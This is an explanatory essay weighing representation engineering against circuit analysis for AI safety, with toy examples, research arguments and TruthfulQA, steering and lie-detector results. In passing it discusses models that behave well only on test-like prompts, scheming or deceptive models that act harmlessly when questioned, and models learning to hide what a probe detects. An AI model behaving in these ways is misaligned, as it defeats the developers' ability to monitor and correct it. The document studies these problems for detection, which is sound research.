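# Representation engineering and circuit analysis: which has done more for AI safety?

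## The two approaches, and what counts as a usable safety result

Representation engineering and circuit analysis are two approaches to interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. In representation engineering, researchers pick a concept, such as honesty, and look for the pattern of internal activity that goes with it. In circuit analysis, they start from the network's components and try to work out, connection by connection, how they produce a behaviour. Representation engineering is therefore called "top-down" and circuit analysis "bottom-up".

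Much of the interest in both approaches comes from AI safety. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but they do not choose what it learns, and they usually find out by sending prompts and reading the replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why replies can be weak evidence. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can reach identical answers by different methods, one of which fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also have learned to recognise test-like prompts and behave well only on those. Examining a model's internals could in principle catch these problems, though Barez and colleagues add that researchers have hardly tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou, who both worked on *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and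 colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out representation engineering as a field, argue that the top-down approach has produced usable safety results and the bottom-up approach almost none.

### Concept directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation in a current model has thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons, in which texts about cats produce activations that average (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction".

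A concept direction is a direction along which a concept varies. Averaging a model's activations over cat texts gives a crude direction for cats, because the average also includes whatever cat texts share with all other texts. Subtracting the average activation over texts without cats removes the shared part. Researchers call this method difference of means.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a model produces (2, 1) and (4, 1) on two honest statements and (1, 1) and (1, 3) on two dishonest ones. The honest average is (3, 1) and the dishonest average is (1, 2). The difference, (2, −1), is the honesty direction. On average, the honest statements have a larger first number and a smaller second one.

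A linear probe uses that direction as a detector. It multiplies each number in an activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results, which here means twice the first number minus the second. The honest average scores 5 and the dishonest average 0, so the natural cut-off is halfway, at 2.5. All four examples fall on the correct side. A new statement with the activation (3, 2) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as honest.

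A steering vector is the same direction used to change what the model does. Adding half of it, (1, −0.5), moves the activation to (4, 1.5), which scores 6.5, and the model computes the rest of its reply from the altered numbers. Subtracting half gives (2, 2.5), which scores 1.5 and lies on the dishonest side. A researcher can also delete the direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along (2, −1), which leaves (1.4, 2.8), with a score of zero. In this example the average dishonest statement also scores zero, so "removing" a concept can amount to pushing towards its opposite.

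In practice, extraction requires more carefully constructed examples. Zou and colleagues use a procedure called linear artificial tomography. They write a prompt that makes the model consider the concept, for instance by asking how truthful a passage is, and record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Then they pair up the recordings, subtract one from the other in each pair, and find the direction along which the differences vary most (the first principal component). Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough. Finding the direction requires no labels, but they use some labelled examples to choose the best layer and to determine which end of the direction means "true". For a behaviour such as lying, they run the same material under two opposed instructions and compare the activations at each token of the reply.

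"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" also describes methods of control beyond a fixed vector, which pushes every input the same way. One is a contrast vector, the difference between the model's activations when the same input is run under two opposed prompts. The paper reports that contrast vectors are much stronger, but they require extra computation every time the model runs. Another method avoids this by fine-tuning small add-on weight matrices until the model's activations land where the contrast vector would have pushed them. Representation engineering can therefore change a model permanently as well as steer it temporarily.

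All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts lie roughly along straight lines in activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for a weak version, in which some concepts are linear, than for a strong version, in which all are. They also warn that if a network stores many concepts in overlapping directions, steering along one can disturb others, and several steering vectors applied together can amplify or cancel each other.

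Two further limits apply to probes in particular. A probe depends on the examples behind it: as Astral Codex Ten observes, a model might have separate directions for cats as animals, as pets and as metaphors, and the researcher may have sampled only one. And a probe with perfect accuracy shows only that information about honesty is present in the activation. Whether the model uses that information is another question, and Zou and colleagues sort the evidence on it into four kinds:

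- Correlation: the score predicts the concept, ideally on unfamiliar data as well.
- Manipulation: strengthening or weakening the direction changes behaviour, compared with a baseline.
- Termination: removing the direction damages the behaviour, so the direction was necessary for it.
- Recovery: after complete removal of the concept, putting the direction back restores the behaviour, so the direction is sufficient.

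Most of their own experiments use correlation or manipulation. They also warn that a direction which works well for reading a model may fail to control it.

### Circuits, features and attribution graphs

A circuit analyst looking at the same activation, (3, 2), would ask which parts of the network wrote those two numbers and which later parts read them. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single token. Each component reads a running list of numbers called the residual stream, computes something from it and writes the result back by adding it to the list. An activation taken from the residual stream is therefore the starting value plus everything that earlier components have added.

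Suppose the starting value in the example was (1, 1), one attention head added (2, 0), and one MLP block added (0, 1). The total is (3, 2), and the probe's score splits in the same way, with 1 from the start, 4 from the head, and −1 from the MLP. The statement scores as honest because of the head. To test the head's role in behaviour, the analyst uses activation patching, which swaps the head's contribution for the one it made on a different text, say (0, 0), and lets the model finish its reply. The activation drops to (1, 2) and the score to zero, but the test of behaviour is whether the reply changes. To calculate a component's importance, the analyst takes some measure of the model's output in a normal run and subtracts the same measure after the swap.

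How much the attention head and the steering vector affect the reply also depends on which numbers later components use. Suppose every later component in the toy model uses only the second number. The attention head would have no influence on the reply, because it wrote only to the first number, and the steering vector would work only through its small change to the second. The probe would still separate honest from dishonest statements, so its accuracy would not reveal any of this.

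A circuit is a set of components and their connections that together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the textbook case, the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a second head attends to the position with that information and raises the probability of C as the next token. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour. In larger models the mechanism is messier. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

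Heads and MLP blocks are also large units that do many jobs. Single neurons are hardly easier to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. This is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it has shaped the search for a better unit, the feature, which is ideally a direction with a single meaning.

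The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known tool for finding features. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active entries, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt copy, z the list of feature strengths and λ the weight of the penalty. In the two-dimensional example, a dictionary of a dozen directions might include (1, 1) and (1, 0). The SAE could then write (3, 2) as 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, 0), with every other entry at zero. After training, a person or another model names each entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Because no one specifies the concepts in advance, the dictionary may not contain an entry for honesty.

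An attribution graph connects features into a circuit for one prompt. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, the analyst first replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and use features to imitate what each block computes. The analyst then calculates how strongly each feature active on the prompt contributed to each later one, and draws the result as nodes and arrows leading to the output. The arrows describe the substitute model, which only approximates the original, and the raw graph has so many of them that people have to prune or group it before they can follow it.

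### The comparison with neuroscience

Zou and colleagues explained top-down research using a contrast that David Barack and John Krakauer had drawn between two views of the brain. On the Sherringtonian view, named for Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes, thinking results from signals passing between particular neurons along particular connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named for John Hopfield's work on distributed computation, thinking is movement through a space of representations made up of patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons.

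A monkey watches a cloud of drifting dots and has to look in the direction most of them are moving. A Sherringtonian explains the choice by following the signal from cell to cell. Cells in one brain area respond to motion and excite cells in a second area, which add up the evidence until the total crosses a threshold and the eyes move. A Hopfieldian pools recordings from many cells and plots them as one point moving through a space, with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the choice. For the Hopfieldian, the point's path explains the decision, and the wiring between cells is a lower-level explanation of the space.

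Zou and colleagues compare circuit analysis to the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience and representation engineering to the Hopfieldian view. The parallel helps readers remember who studies what, but it is weak evidence about which approach suits AI, because neuroscientists still argue about the original two views. A 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers, treated the opposition as a problem to work on. Artificial networks are also much more accessible than brains. With enough access, a researcher can record every number in an artificial network and change any of them, which no one can do with a living brain, so some of what makes wiring-level explanation hard in neuroscience does not apply to AI.

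### Sorting the studies

Most studies can be classified by how the researchers found what they describe. A study is top-down if they chose a concept and found its direction from examples, and bottom-up if they found the parts by decomposing the network or tracing its connections. The classification doesn't depend on what they did with the finding afterwards, so a steering vector computed from a difference of means is top-down even when an experiment shows that it causes the behaviour.

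SAEs are an awkward case for this rule. An SAE feature is a direction in activation space, and a researcher can score activations along it or add it to them, just as with an honesty direction. But the SAE's dictionary exists before anyone asks about honesty, so it counts as bottom-up under the rule, even when a researcher later searches the dictionary for an honesty feature and steers with it.

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal links. Circuit analysis clearly qualifies, but the field's boundary is disputed, so the label does not settle such cases. Barez and colleagues require only that a study engage with a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them, a definition that also includes steering. Some newer tools fit neither approach. Astral Codex Ten describes activation verbalisers, models that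 learn to translate another model's activations into plain English without using a concept chosen in advance or tracing connections.

### Four steps for a safety result

Interpretability papers report different kinds of success, from a striking example to a monitor that runs on live traffic. Barez and colleagues complain that authors often choose cases where a method does well, leave out failures, and skip the comparison with simpler alternatives. A four-step scale distinguishes these kinds of success.

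1. Shown on chosen examples. The method works on cases that the researchers selected.
2. Beats the best cheap baseline on held-out data. A baseline is the cheaper method that a new one has to outdo, such as rewording the prompt, fine-tuning the model or reading its output. Held-out data are cases that played no part in building the method.
3. Holds under changed conditions. The advantage survives other topics, longer conversations, other models, or people who are trying to defeat the method.
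4. Changed a decision, or runs in a deployed system. A developer delayed or altered a model because of the finding, or uses the method on a product.

The honesty probe from the example has reached step one at best, since it sorted the four statements it was built from. To reach step two, it would have to catch lies in new transcripts more reliably than a second language model that just reads them. Step three would involve testing it on lies in another language, or on a model that has been trained further since the probe was made. A usable safety result beats its baselines, holds on new cases and could change a decision about a model. In practice, that means reaching step three on a question that a developer actually faces.

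A result can reach the fourth step without meeting the earlier ones. A company can deploy a monitor because it costs little to run, without comparing it with the alternatives, and a wrong finding can influence a decision. Reports of use therefore also need checking against steps two and three.

Step two can also be hard to apply. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one. If an internal method could show that a capability is absent, no simpler method would do the same. The fair comparison would then be with other internal measurements, such as random directions or single neurons.

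The scale measures use and leaves out how well anyone understands the model. Barez and colleagues propose separate criteria for explanations, including how much of a behaviour an explanation covers and whether it stays the same when the analysis starts from a different random seed. A circuit could do well on those criteria and still be at step one as a safety result, and a steering vector could reach step four even if nobody can say why it works.

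## The argument for working top-down, and the replies

The case for working top-down comes mainly from three sources. Zou and colleagues made it in their 2023 paper, and Zou repeated it for a wider audience in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott then turned it into an argument about where research effort should go in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Hendrycks and Zou co-wrote the 2023 paper, so they are assessing an approach they helped develop. Zou's talk also featured Cygnet, a family of models that he and his colleagues had trained with a related technique and entered in a contest at the company Gray Swan AI, where people tried to trick models into harmful replies.

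The three texts take different positions. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues call bottom-up research inadequate on its own and want both top-down and bottom-up work, with "staircases" between the levels. In his talk, Zou says combining the two can be interesting. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability and advise planners to assume that it will not succeed, though they would let some exploration continue.

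Top-down research deserves a place if it works. The critics' later position, that circuit analysis should shrink, also requires evidence that the next researcher would achieve more elsewhere, and Hendrycks and Hiscott do not compare what the two approaches have cost. In the forum post *SAE vs. RepE*, one reader wondered why the essay treats the two as rivals when both could be valuable tools.

### Emergence

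Zou hopes to find rules for neural networks like the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives a gas's pressure P from its volume V, amount n, temperature T and a constant R. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to track, but Zou says that statistical mechanics "protects" the law, meaning that anyone who wants the pressure can ignore the molecules. The law is his main example of emergence, the appearance of patterns in a whole system that are absent from its parts. His other example is the rule that a word's rank predicts its frequency, so the second most common word in a language appears roughly half as often as the first.

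Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules, and psychologists explain behaviour without measuring every neuron. Zou and colleagues argue that a programmer could in principle understand a program from its assembly code, the low-level instructions that the processor runs, but that this is rarely a useful way to study it.

The gas law also fails, and physicists know when. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law predicts a pressure of 1 bar, which is right to within 1%. For the same gas compressed into half a litre, it predicts 50 bar, but the true pressure is roughly a fifth lower. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals explained the difference by looking at the molecules, which attract one another and take up room. His corrected equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, uses the constants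 a for the attraction and b for the room, and it predicts 40 bar for the compressed gas. Statistical mechanics justifies the simple law only while the molecules are far apart.

The three texts contain no comparable account for concept directions. When Zou and colleagues extracted directions from small random samples of quiz questions, a small fraction of the samples gave much lower accuracy than the average. They attributed this to superficial features that the sampled questions happened to share. This explains a failure after it has happened, but a user would need to know in advance whether a new direction had the same flaw.

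In his talk, Zou replies that, in practice, directions found from perhaps 128 examples in a rigid format kept working with other prompts, styles and settings. Engineers have often relied on rules with no better support than that. But a safety monitor matters most when a model behaves unlike anything in the tests, and past successes are weak evidence about that case unless someone knows why they happened.

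Large-scale physical laws work when small-scale events affect large-scale ones only through a few quantities, such as heat or strain. Physicists call this condition scale separation. It lets an engineer work out whether a bridge will stand without modelling the crystals in its steel. The forum post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* applies the idea to language models. Low-level mechanisms such as induction heads may be largely separate from higher-level ones, such as the parsing of grammar, and perhaps only a couple of high-level behaviours are active at any one token. A check for deception could then take very little compute.

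The post's author offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction, and agrees with the critics that understanding a network down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable. If the story is right, top-down methods would have their equivalent of statistical mechanics. The author thinks a technique could work even if nobody had proved the separation. But to confirm the separation, someone would have to study the small mechanisms closely enough to show that their effects do not reach the higher level.

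Emergence is also a weaker objection to mechanisms than it seems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field is not reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels. A firing neuron is part of one mechanism, and another mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, makes it fire. Neither level is the true one, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to do.

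Weather forecasting fits this view rather well. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture pass between them. That still explains the weather by parts and causal links, although the parts are bigger. But if a mechanism can have parts of any size, some steering experiments may qualify as mechanistic too, and the argument doesn't establish that attention heads or SAE features are the right parts to pick.

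Zou and colleagues also use emergence to argue for top-down control. They warn that changing the low-level parts of a complex system has diffuse and unexpected effects elsewhere, and they point out that safety engineers commonly work from the top down. The warning also applies to steering, because steering along one concept direction can disturb others. Only experiments can settle which intervention has fewer side effects.

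### Networks that survive the loss of a layer

Zou and colleagues think circuits are unlikely to fully explain a neural network, even in principle. They cite Veit and colleagues (2016), who deleted whole layers from residual networks and found the networks surprisingly robust. Residual networks are image classifiers in which each layer adds to a running list of numbers, much as a transformer's layers do. Later studies found similar properties in language models. Zou and colleagues infer that such networks refine a representation a little at a time, and that a purely circuit-based account cannot be right. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the robustness a strong argument for working top-down.

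Suppose a model refuses a request once its activation lies more than 2.5 units along a refusal direction, and five layers each add 1 unit, for a total of 5. Deleting any one layer leaves 4, so the model still refuses. A researcher who deletes layers one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Deleting three leaves 2, and the model complies.

The toy case supports part of the argument. The position along the refusal direction predicts the model's behaviour every time, and no single layer does, so the direction is the better unit for prediction. But the model still has a mechanism, in which five layers push the same way and any three are enough. Unlike the direction, a description of this mechanism shows how many layers a fault or an attacker would have to disable. Redundancy therefore rules out explanations in which every part is indispensable, but not explanations in which the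 mechanism is distributed across several parts.

Redundancy makes circuits harder to find. Zou and colleagues cite a study of self-repair in language models, in which later components make up for a missing one. Activation patching will therefore underestimate the importance of any component that has a backup. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended full reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A commenter who supports most of that research replied that self-repair had made them less optimistic about it in practice. Top-down researchers face the same ambiguity when they delete a concept direction and the behaviour survives, since the model may have had another way to produce it.

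Another reason not to read too much into these deletions is that a model's average performance on ordinary prompts can hold steady while its handling of a few rare ones changes completely. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that models "largely retain the same overall behaviors" without whole layers, but they also insist that the risks often arise in rare cases.

### Compression and edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". They argue that a short explanation has to leave out the long tail of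 odd cases that the model needed its complexity to handle.

They also question whether there is any reasoning simple enough for people to understand. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often cannot say why, because countless small influences fed into the choice. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes, among the sceptical positions its author often meets, the more general worry that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless to people.

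A concept direction, however, compresses a model far more than a circuit does. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, one of the models that Zou and colleagues used, an activation and a direction each have 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, a direction takes about 16 kilobytes and the weights take about 140 gigabytes, more than eight million times as much. A probe then reduces each activation to a single score.

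The best defence of probes is that they only read off a result the model has already computed. Recognising a lie is complicated and uses all of the model's weights, but a probe can detect the result without explaining that process. This covers edge cases only if the model represents strange lies along the same direction as textbook ones, which researchers would have to test. Circuit analysts can give the same defence, since explaining why a model refused one request doesn't require summarising the whole model.

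So the compression argument counts mainly against explaining an entire network. The commenter on Gao argues that even answering one question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would overturn the answer, which requires accounting for all the network's detail again. The commenter is right, and the point applies equally to a probe that finds no sign of deception, but most uses do not require perfection. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, think a decent approximation might be enough to debug a mysterious failure or to detect a model that is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

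An explanation can also be a catalogue that people search, so no one person has to hold it all in mind. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* reports that Anthropic, the AI company he heads, found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and uses AI to help label features. He also estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the catalogue covers at most about 3% of the concepts, and the edge cases may well be among the rest.

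### The record of failures

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue by induction. They list five lines of research that raised hopes and then disappointed, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". The list mixes several kinds of research.

| Research | What the researchers did | What went wrong | Did they trace a circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (from 2015) | Looked for images that strongly activate a single neuron | Neurons often responded to unrelated things, and typical images were hard to interpret | No, they described single neurons |
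| Saliency maps | Highlighted the parts of an input that mattered most to a decision | Some maps barely changed when layers held random values | No, they described inputs |
| The BERT "illusion" (2021) | Looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of BERT, a language model | The pattern vanished with a different dataset | No, they described a single neuron |
| Chinchilla (2023) | Traced the components behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter model | The work took months and gave a partial explanation | Yes |
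| Sparse autoencoders | Split activations into features | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent | No, though features can serve as parts of circuits |

Only the Chinchilla researchers traced a circuit. Saliency maps fit the list worst. In 2023, Zou and colleagues discussed both saliency maps and feature visualisation separately from mechanistic interpretability. But Zou placed saliency maps on the mechanistic side in his talk, and Hendrycks and Hiscott count them against mechanistic interpretability.

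The other four items do all aim to explain a network through small parts, so there is some reason to generalize from them. In the neuron studies especially, researchers found a tidy meaning for a part, but it did not hold on wider data. Concept directions can fail in the same way, as the superficial features in Zou and colleagues' unlucky samples show. Those samples did not involve neurons or circuits.

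Hendrycks and Hiscott also chose failures and left out results that held up, such as the induction circuit in small models, so their list can't be used to work out a failure rate. Their "more than a decade" of effort includes the years when the field studied image classifiers. Amodei says Anthropic laid the mathematical foundations for its work on language models only in 2021. Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute the field's appeal to mathematically minded researchers' taste for neat explanations, and its funding partly to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Even if they are right, these motives don't show whether the research works.

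The entry on sparse autoencoders is the most persuasive, because it is recent and comes from people who had invested heavily in the method. The essay's two online versions differ about what those people decided. The newsletter version opens with the statement that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability, while the same sentence on the AI Frontiers website mentions only sparse autoencoders.

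The website version is the accurate one. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were deprioritising "fundamental SAE research" for the moment but would keep SAEs as a tool. Their new directions included studying models that reason at length before answering and models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. They did think the field had probably over-invested in SAEs and that the method was unlikely to be a game-changer. This is a serious criticism of SAEs, but the team was continuing to work on interpretability.

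### The case for waiting

Amodei concedes part of the critics' point about results, writing that there is still a gap between abstract theory and practical value. He favors investing anyway because a deceptive model would also behave deceptively when questioned, so developers need to look inside it. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, like an MRI scan for AI. He also writes that Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Like the critics, he has a stake in the outcome, since Anthropic intends to use interpretability for commercial advantage.

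Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison suits the top-down approach better. They have a point, since nothing in the 2027 goal requires circuits. If Anthropic reaches it with probes and steering vectors, the critics will have been right about the method. Amodei's timeline is also a problem. His estimate of five to ten years puts the full scan between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The scan might come after the systems he most wants to examine, which is why he describes the situation as a race.

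Gao defends the original aim of understanding networks completely. He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little information, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model that might be scheming acts exactly as a harmless one would. He also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

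For evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with a 2022 study of how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit in that study contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and the researchers did not try to explain the MLP blocks. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also pass a slightly harder test. They replace everything outside the circuit with its average value over general training text, whereas the earlier study used averages over text from the task itself.

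The comparison is not quite like for like, because Gao's team trained new models with unusually sparse connections. Gao thinks the technique could extend to existing models, but he calls this a guess. He also admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding might be impossible.

Another commenter on his essay gives a reason to keep trying. If developers train a model against a probe's score, the model may learn to hide what the probe detects, and deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Zou accepts the first point, saying that a measurement stops being a good one when it becomes the target. The claim that deeper understanding would be harder to evade is still a conjecture.

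The long bet rests on a general claim that basic research takes a long time to become useful. In a comment on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader asks others to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. A sceptic in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* grants that a field can be far from useful and get there slowly. But people can use this claim to defend bad programmes as well as good ones. Newton, for example, could have used it to defend the years he spent on alchemy.

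Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, suggests a way to limit the losses. His team at Google DeepMind has given up on near-complete understanding. He still wants researchers to follow their curiosity, but for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, before testing their findings on an objective task that stands in for a real safety problem. Gao also wants measurable feedback, but on whether explanations survive harder tests rather than on whether researchers can do tasks better. A research programme could improve for years by Gao's measures and achieve nothing by Nanda's, and this could be true of either a sound basic science in its early years or a dead end.

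One way to tell them apart is to check Amodei's goal for 2027. If auditors with access to a model's internals are by then no better at finding deliberately planted faults than auditors without it, he was wrong about the date, and the field's youth becomes a weaker excuse each year after that. Gao names a nearer milestone, an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. If sparse circuits remain confined to small, specially trained networks and the strictest scores stay at zero despite years of well-funded work, his claim of steady progress is wrong.

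His argument about future systems needs a separate test. Circuit analysts would have to forecast when a safety method that works on one model will fail on its successor, and do so more accurately than colleagues who see only the models' outputs. Proponents of the gas-law argument should likewise have to predict where a concept direction will stop working before anyone sees it fail.

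## Experiments with concept directions and steering

Researchers have tested whether concept directions can be used to detect concepts in a model and to steer its behavior. Most of the best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models, such as Llama 2, that are far weaker than current ones. Researchers have since tested some of these methods under harder conditions, and the lie detectors in particular have done badly.

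### Reading truthfulness from activations

Zou and colleagues tried linear artificial tomography on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model has to pick the one true answer. Standard scoring takes the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues instead took the last-token activation for each answer, scored it along a truthfulness direction as a linear probe would, and chose the answer with the highest score.

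They built the direction three times, each time from a different set of examples: 50 questions from another benchmark, five question-and-answer pairs written by a Llama 2 model, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA. They also tried a baseline that used only prompting, in which the model described each answer's truthfulness with one of seven phrases. They gave each phrase a number between −1 and 1, then averaged the numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each phrase.

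| Llama 2 model | Standard scoring | Prompting baseline | Truthfulness direction (range of three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

The best version of the direction raised the average by 28.4 points, from 32.3% to 60.7%. Prompting the model with a better question raised it by 14.9 points, about half as much.

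The results vary a lot by model, though. In the smallest, prompting added only 1.2 points, while the direction added up to 27.9. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one version of the direction scored 49.6%, below prompting at 50.3%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, prompting achieved almost three quarters of the direction's best gain. The best direction's lead over prompting was 3.9 points at 13 billion parameters and 10.6 at 70 billion, so these three models don't establish that the direction becomes less valuable as models improve. That could still happen if bigger models can put more of what they represent into words.

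The first version used 25 labelled questions to pick the layer and the sign of the direction. That is very little data, but the sign matters because reversing it would select the answer that looks least truthful.

The direction beat prompting in eight of the nine comparisons, on questions not used to build it. This meets step two of the scale, at least for answering multiple-choice questions. Zou and colleagues go further and conclude that the models often knowingly give answers they represent as false, but the table does not establish this. A popular misconception is probable text, so a model can rank it first under standard scoring without anything like an intention to deceive.

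They tested their lie detector much less. They extracted an honesty direction by telling a model to be honest or dishonest, and this direction distinguished the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples. They then summed the scores across 20 middle layers and tried the detector on situations where nobody had told the model to lie. In one, the model plays a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and has to report a grade. The model correctly reports a D−, but it reports a B+ when the user adds that the student must avoid a bad grade. The detector gave the second reply a higher dishonesty score.

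The lie detector also reacted to the words "say that I did better" in a passage where the model explained why it should not lie. A similar detector for immorality reacted to "use the gun" in harmless replies. The detectors may therefore have been responding to the topic of wrongdoing as well as the act. Zou and colleagues left a comprehensive evaluation to later research, so their lie detector was still at an early stage in 2023.

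### Steering towards truthful answers

Steering the model was harder than reading its representations. When Zou and colleagues added a fixed honesty vector to the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy under standard scoring rose from 31.0% to 34.1%, although they could use a direction in the same model to pick out the right answer up to 58.9% of the time. Contrast vectors, which they recomputed for each input, raised accuracy to 47.9% but more than tripled the computation. Fine-tuned add-on weights raised it to 42.3% with almost no extra computation.

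Zou and colleagues highlight a gain of 18.1 points on TruthfulQA in their introduction. This matches the contrast vector's result in the 13-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 35.9% to 54.0%. The prompting baseline reached 50.3% in the same model, 3.7 points below the contrast vector, and the add-on weights reached 47.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, because the prompting baseline only scores answers and does not make the model more likely to produce true ones. Zou and colleagues also tried telling the model to be more truthful, but this did not help.

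Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered a narrower part of the network. They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA answers labeled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output in its truthful direction for every token the model generated.

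A model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false, so the models were scored on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. Steering doubled this combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and raised it from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna, another fine-tuned version. Informativeness, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score, fell from about 93% to 84% in Vicuna and hardly changed in Alpaca. Both models also became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

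The doubling in Alpaca is the result that people tend to remember, but the comparison with other methods on the original LLaMA-7B is more useful. With 5% of the questions available to each method, the combined scores were:

- no intervention: 30.5%
- fine-tuning: 36.1%
- steering: 43.5%
- prompting with a few worked examples: 49.5%
- worked examples and steering together: 51.4%

Steering performed better than fine-tuning but worse than worked examples in the prompt, and adding it to those examples raised the score by 1.9 points. So steering by itself did not reach step two.

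Steering did transfer somewhat to other data. With no further adjustment, it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge). Li and colleagues describe the method as far from sufficient for ensuring truthful answers.

Their most lasting finding may be that the probes' directions, which best separate true from false answers, are not the best for steering. These directions raised the combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for a difference of means and 31.2% for a random direction. Zou and colleagues found something similar when they studied how models represent the desirability of a situation. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified situations most accurately but had little or no effect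 on behaviour. The difference of means did best across their tests of reading, steering and removal. Anyone who wants to steer with a direction therefore has to test it by steering, however accurate it is as a probe.

### How reliably steering changes behaviour

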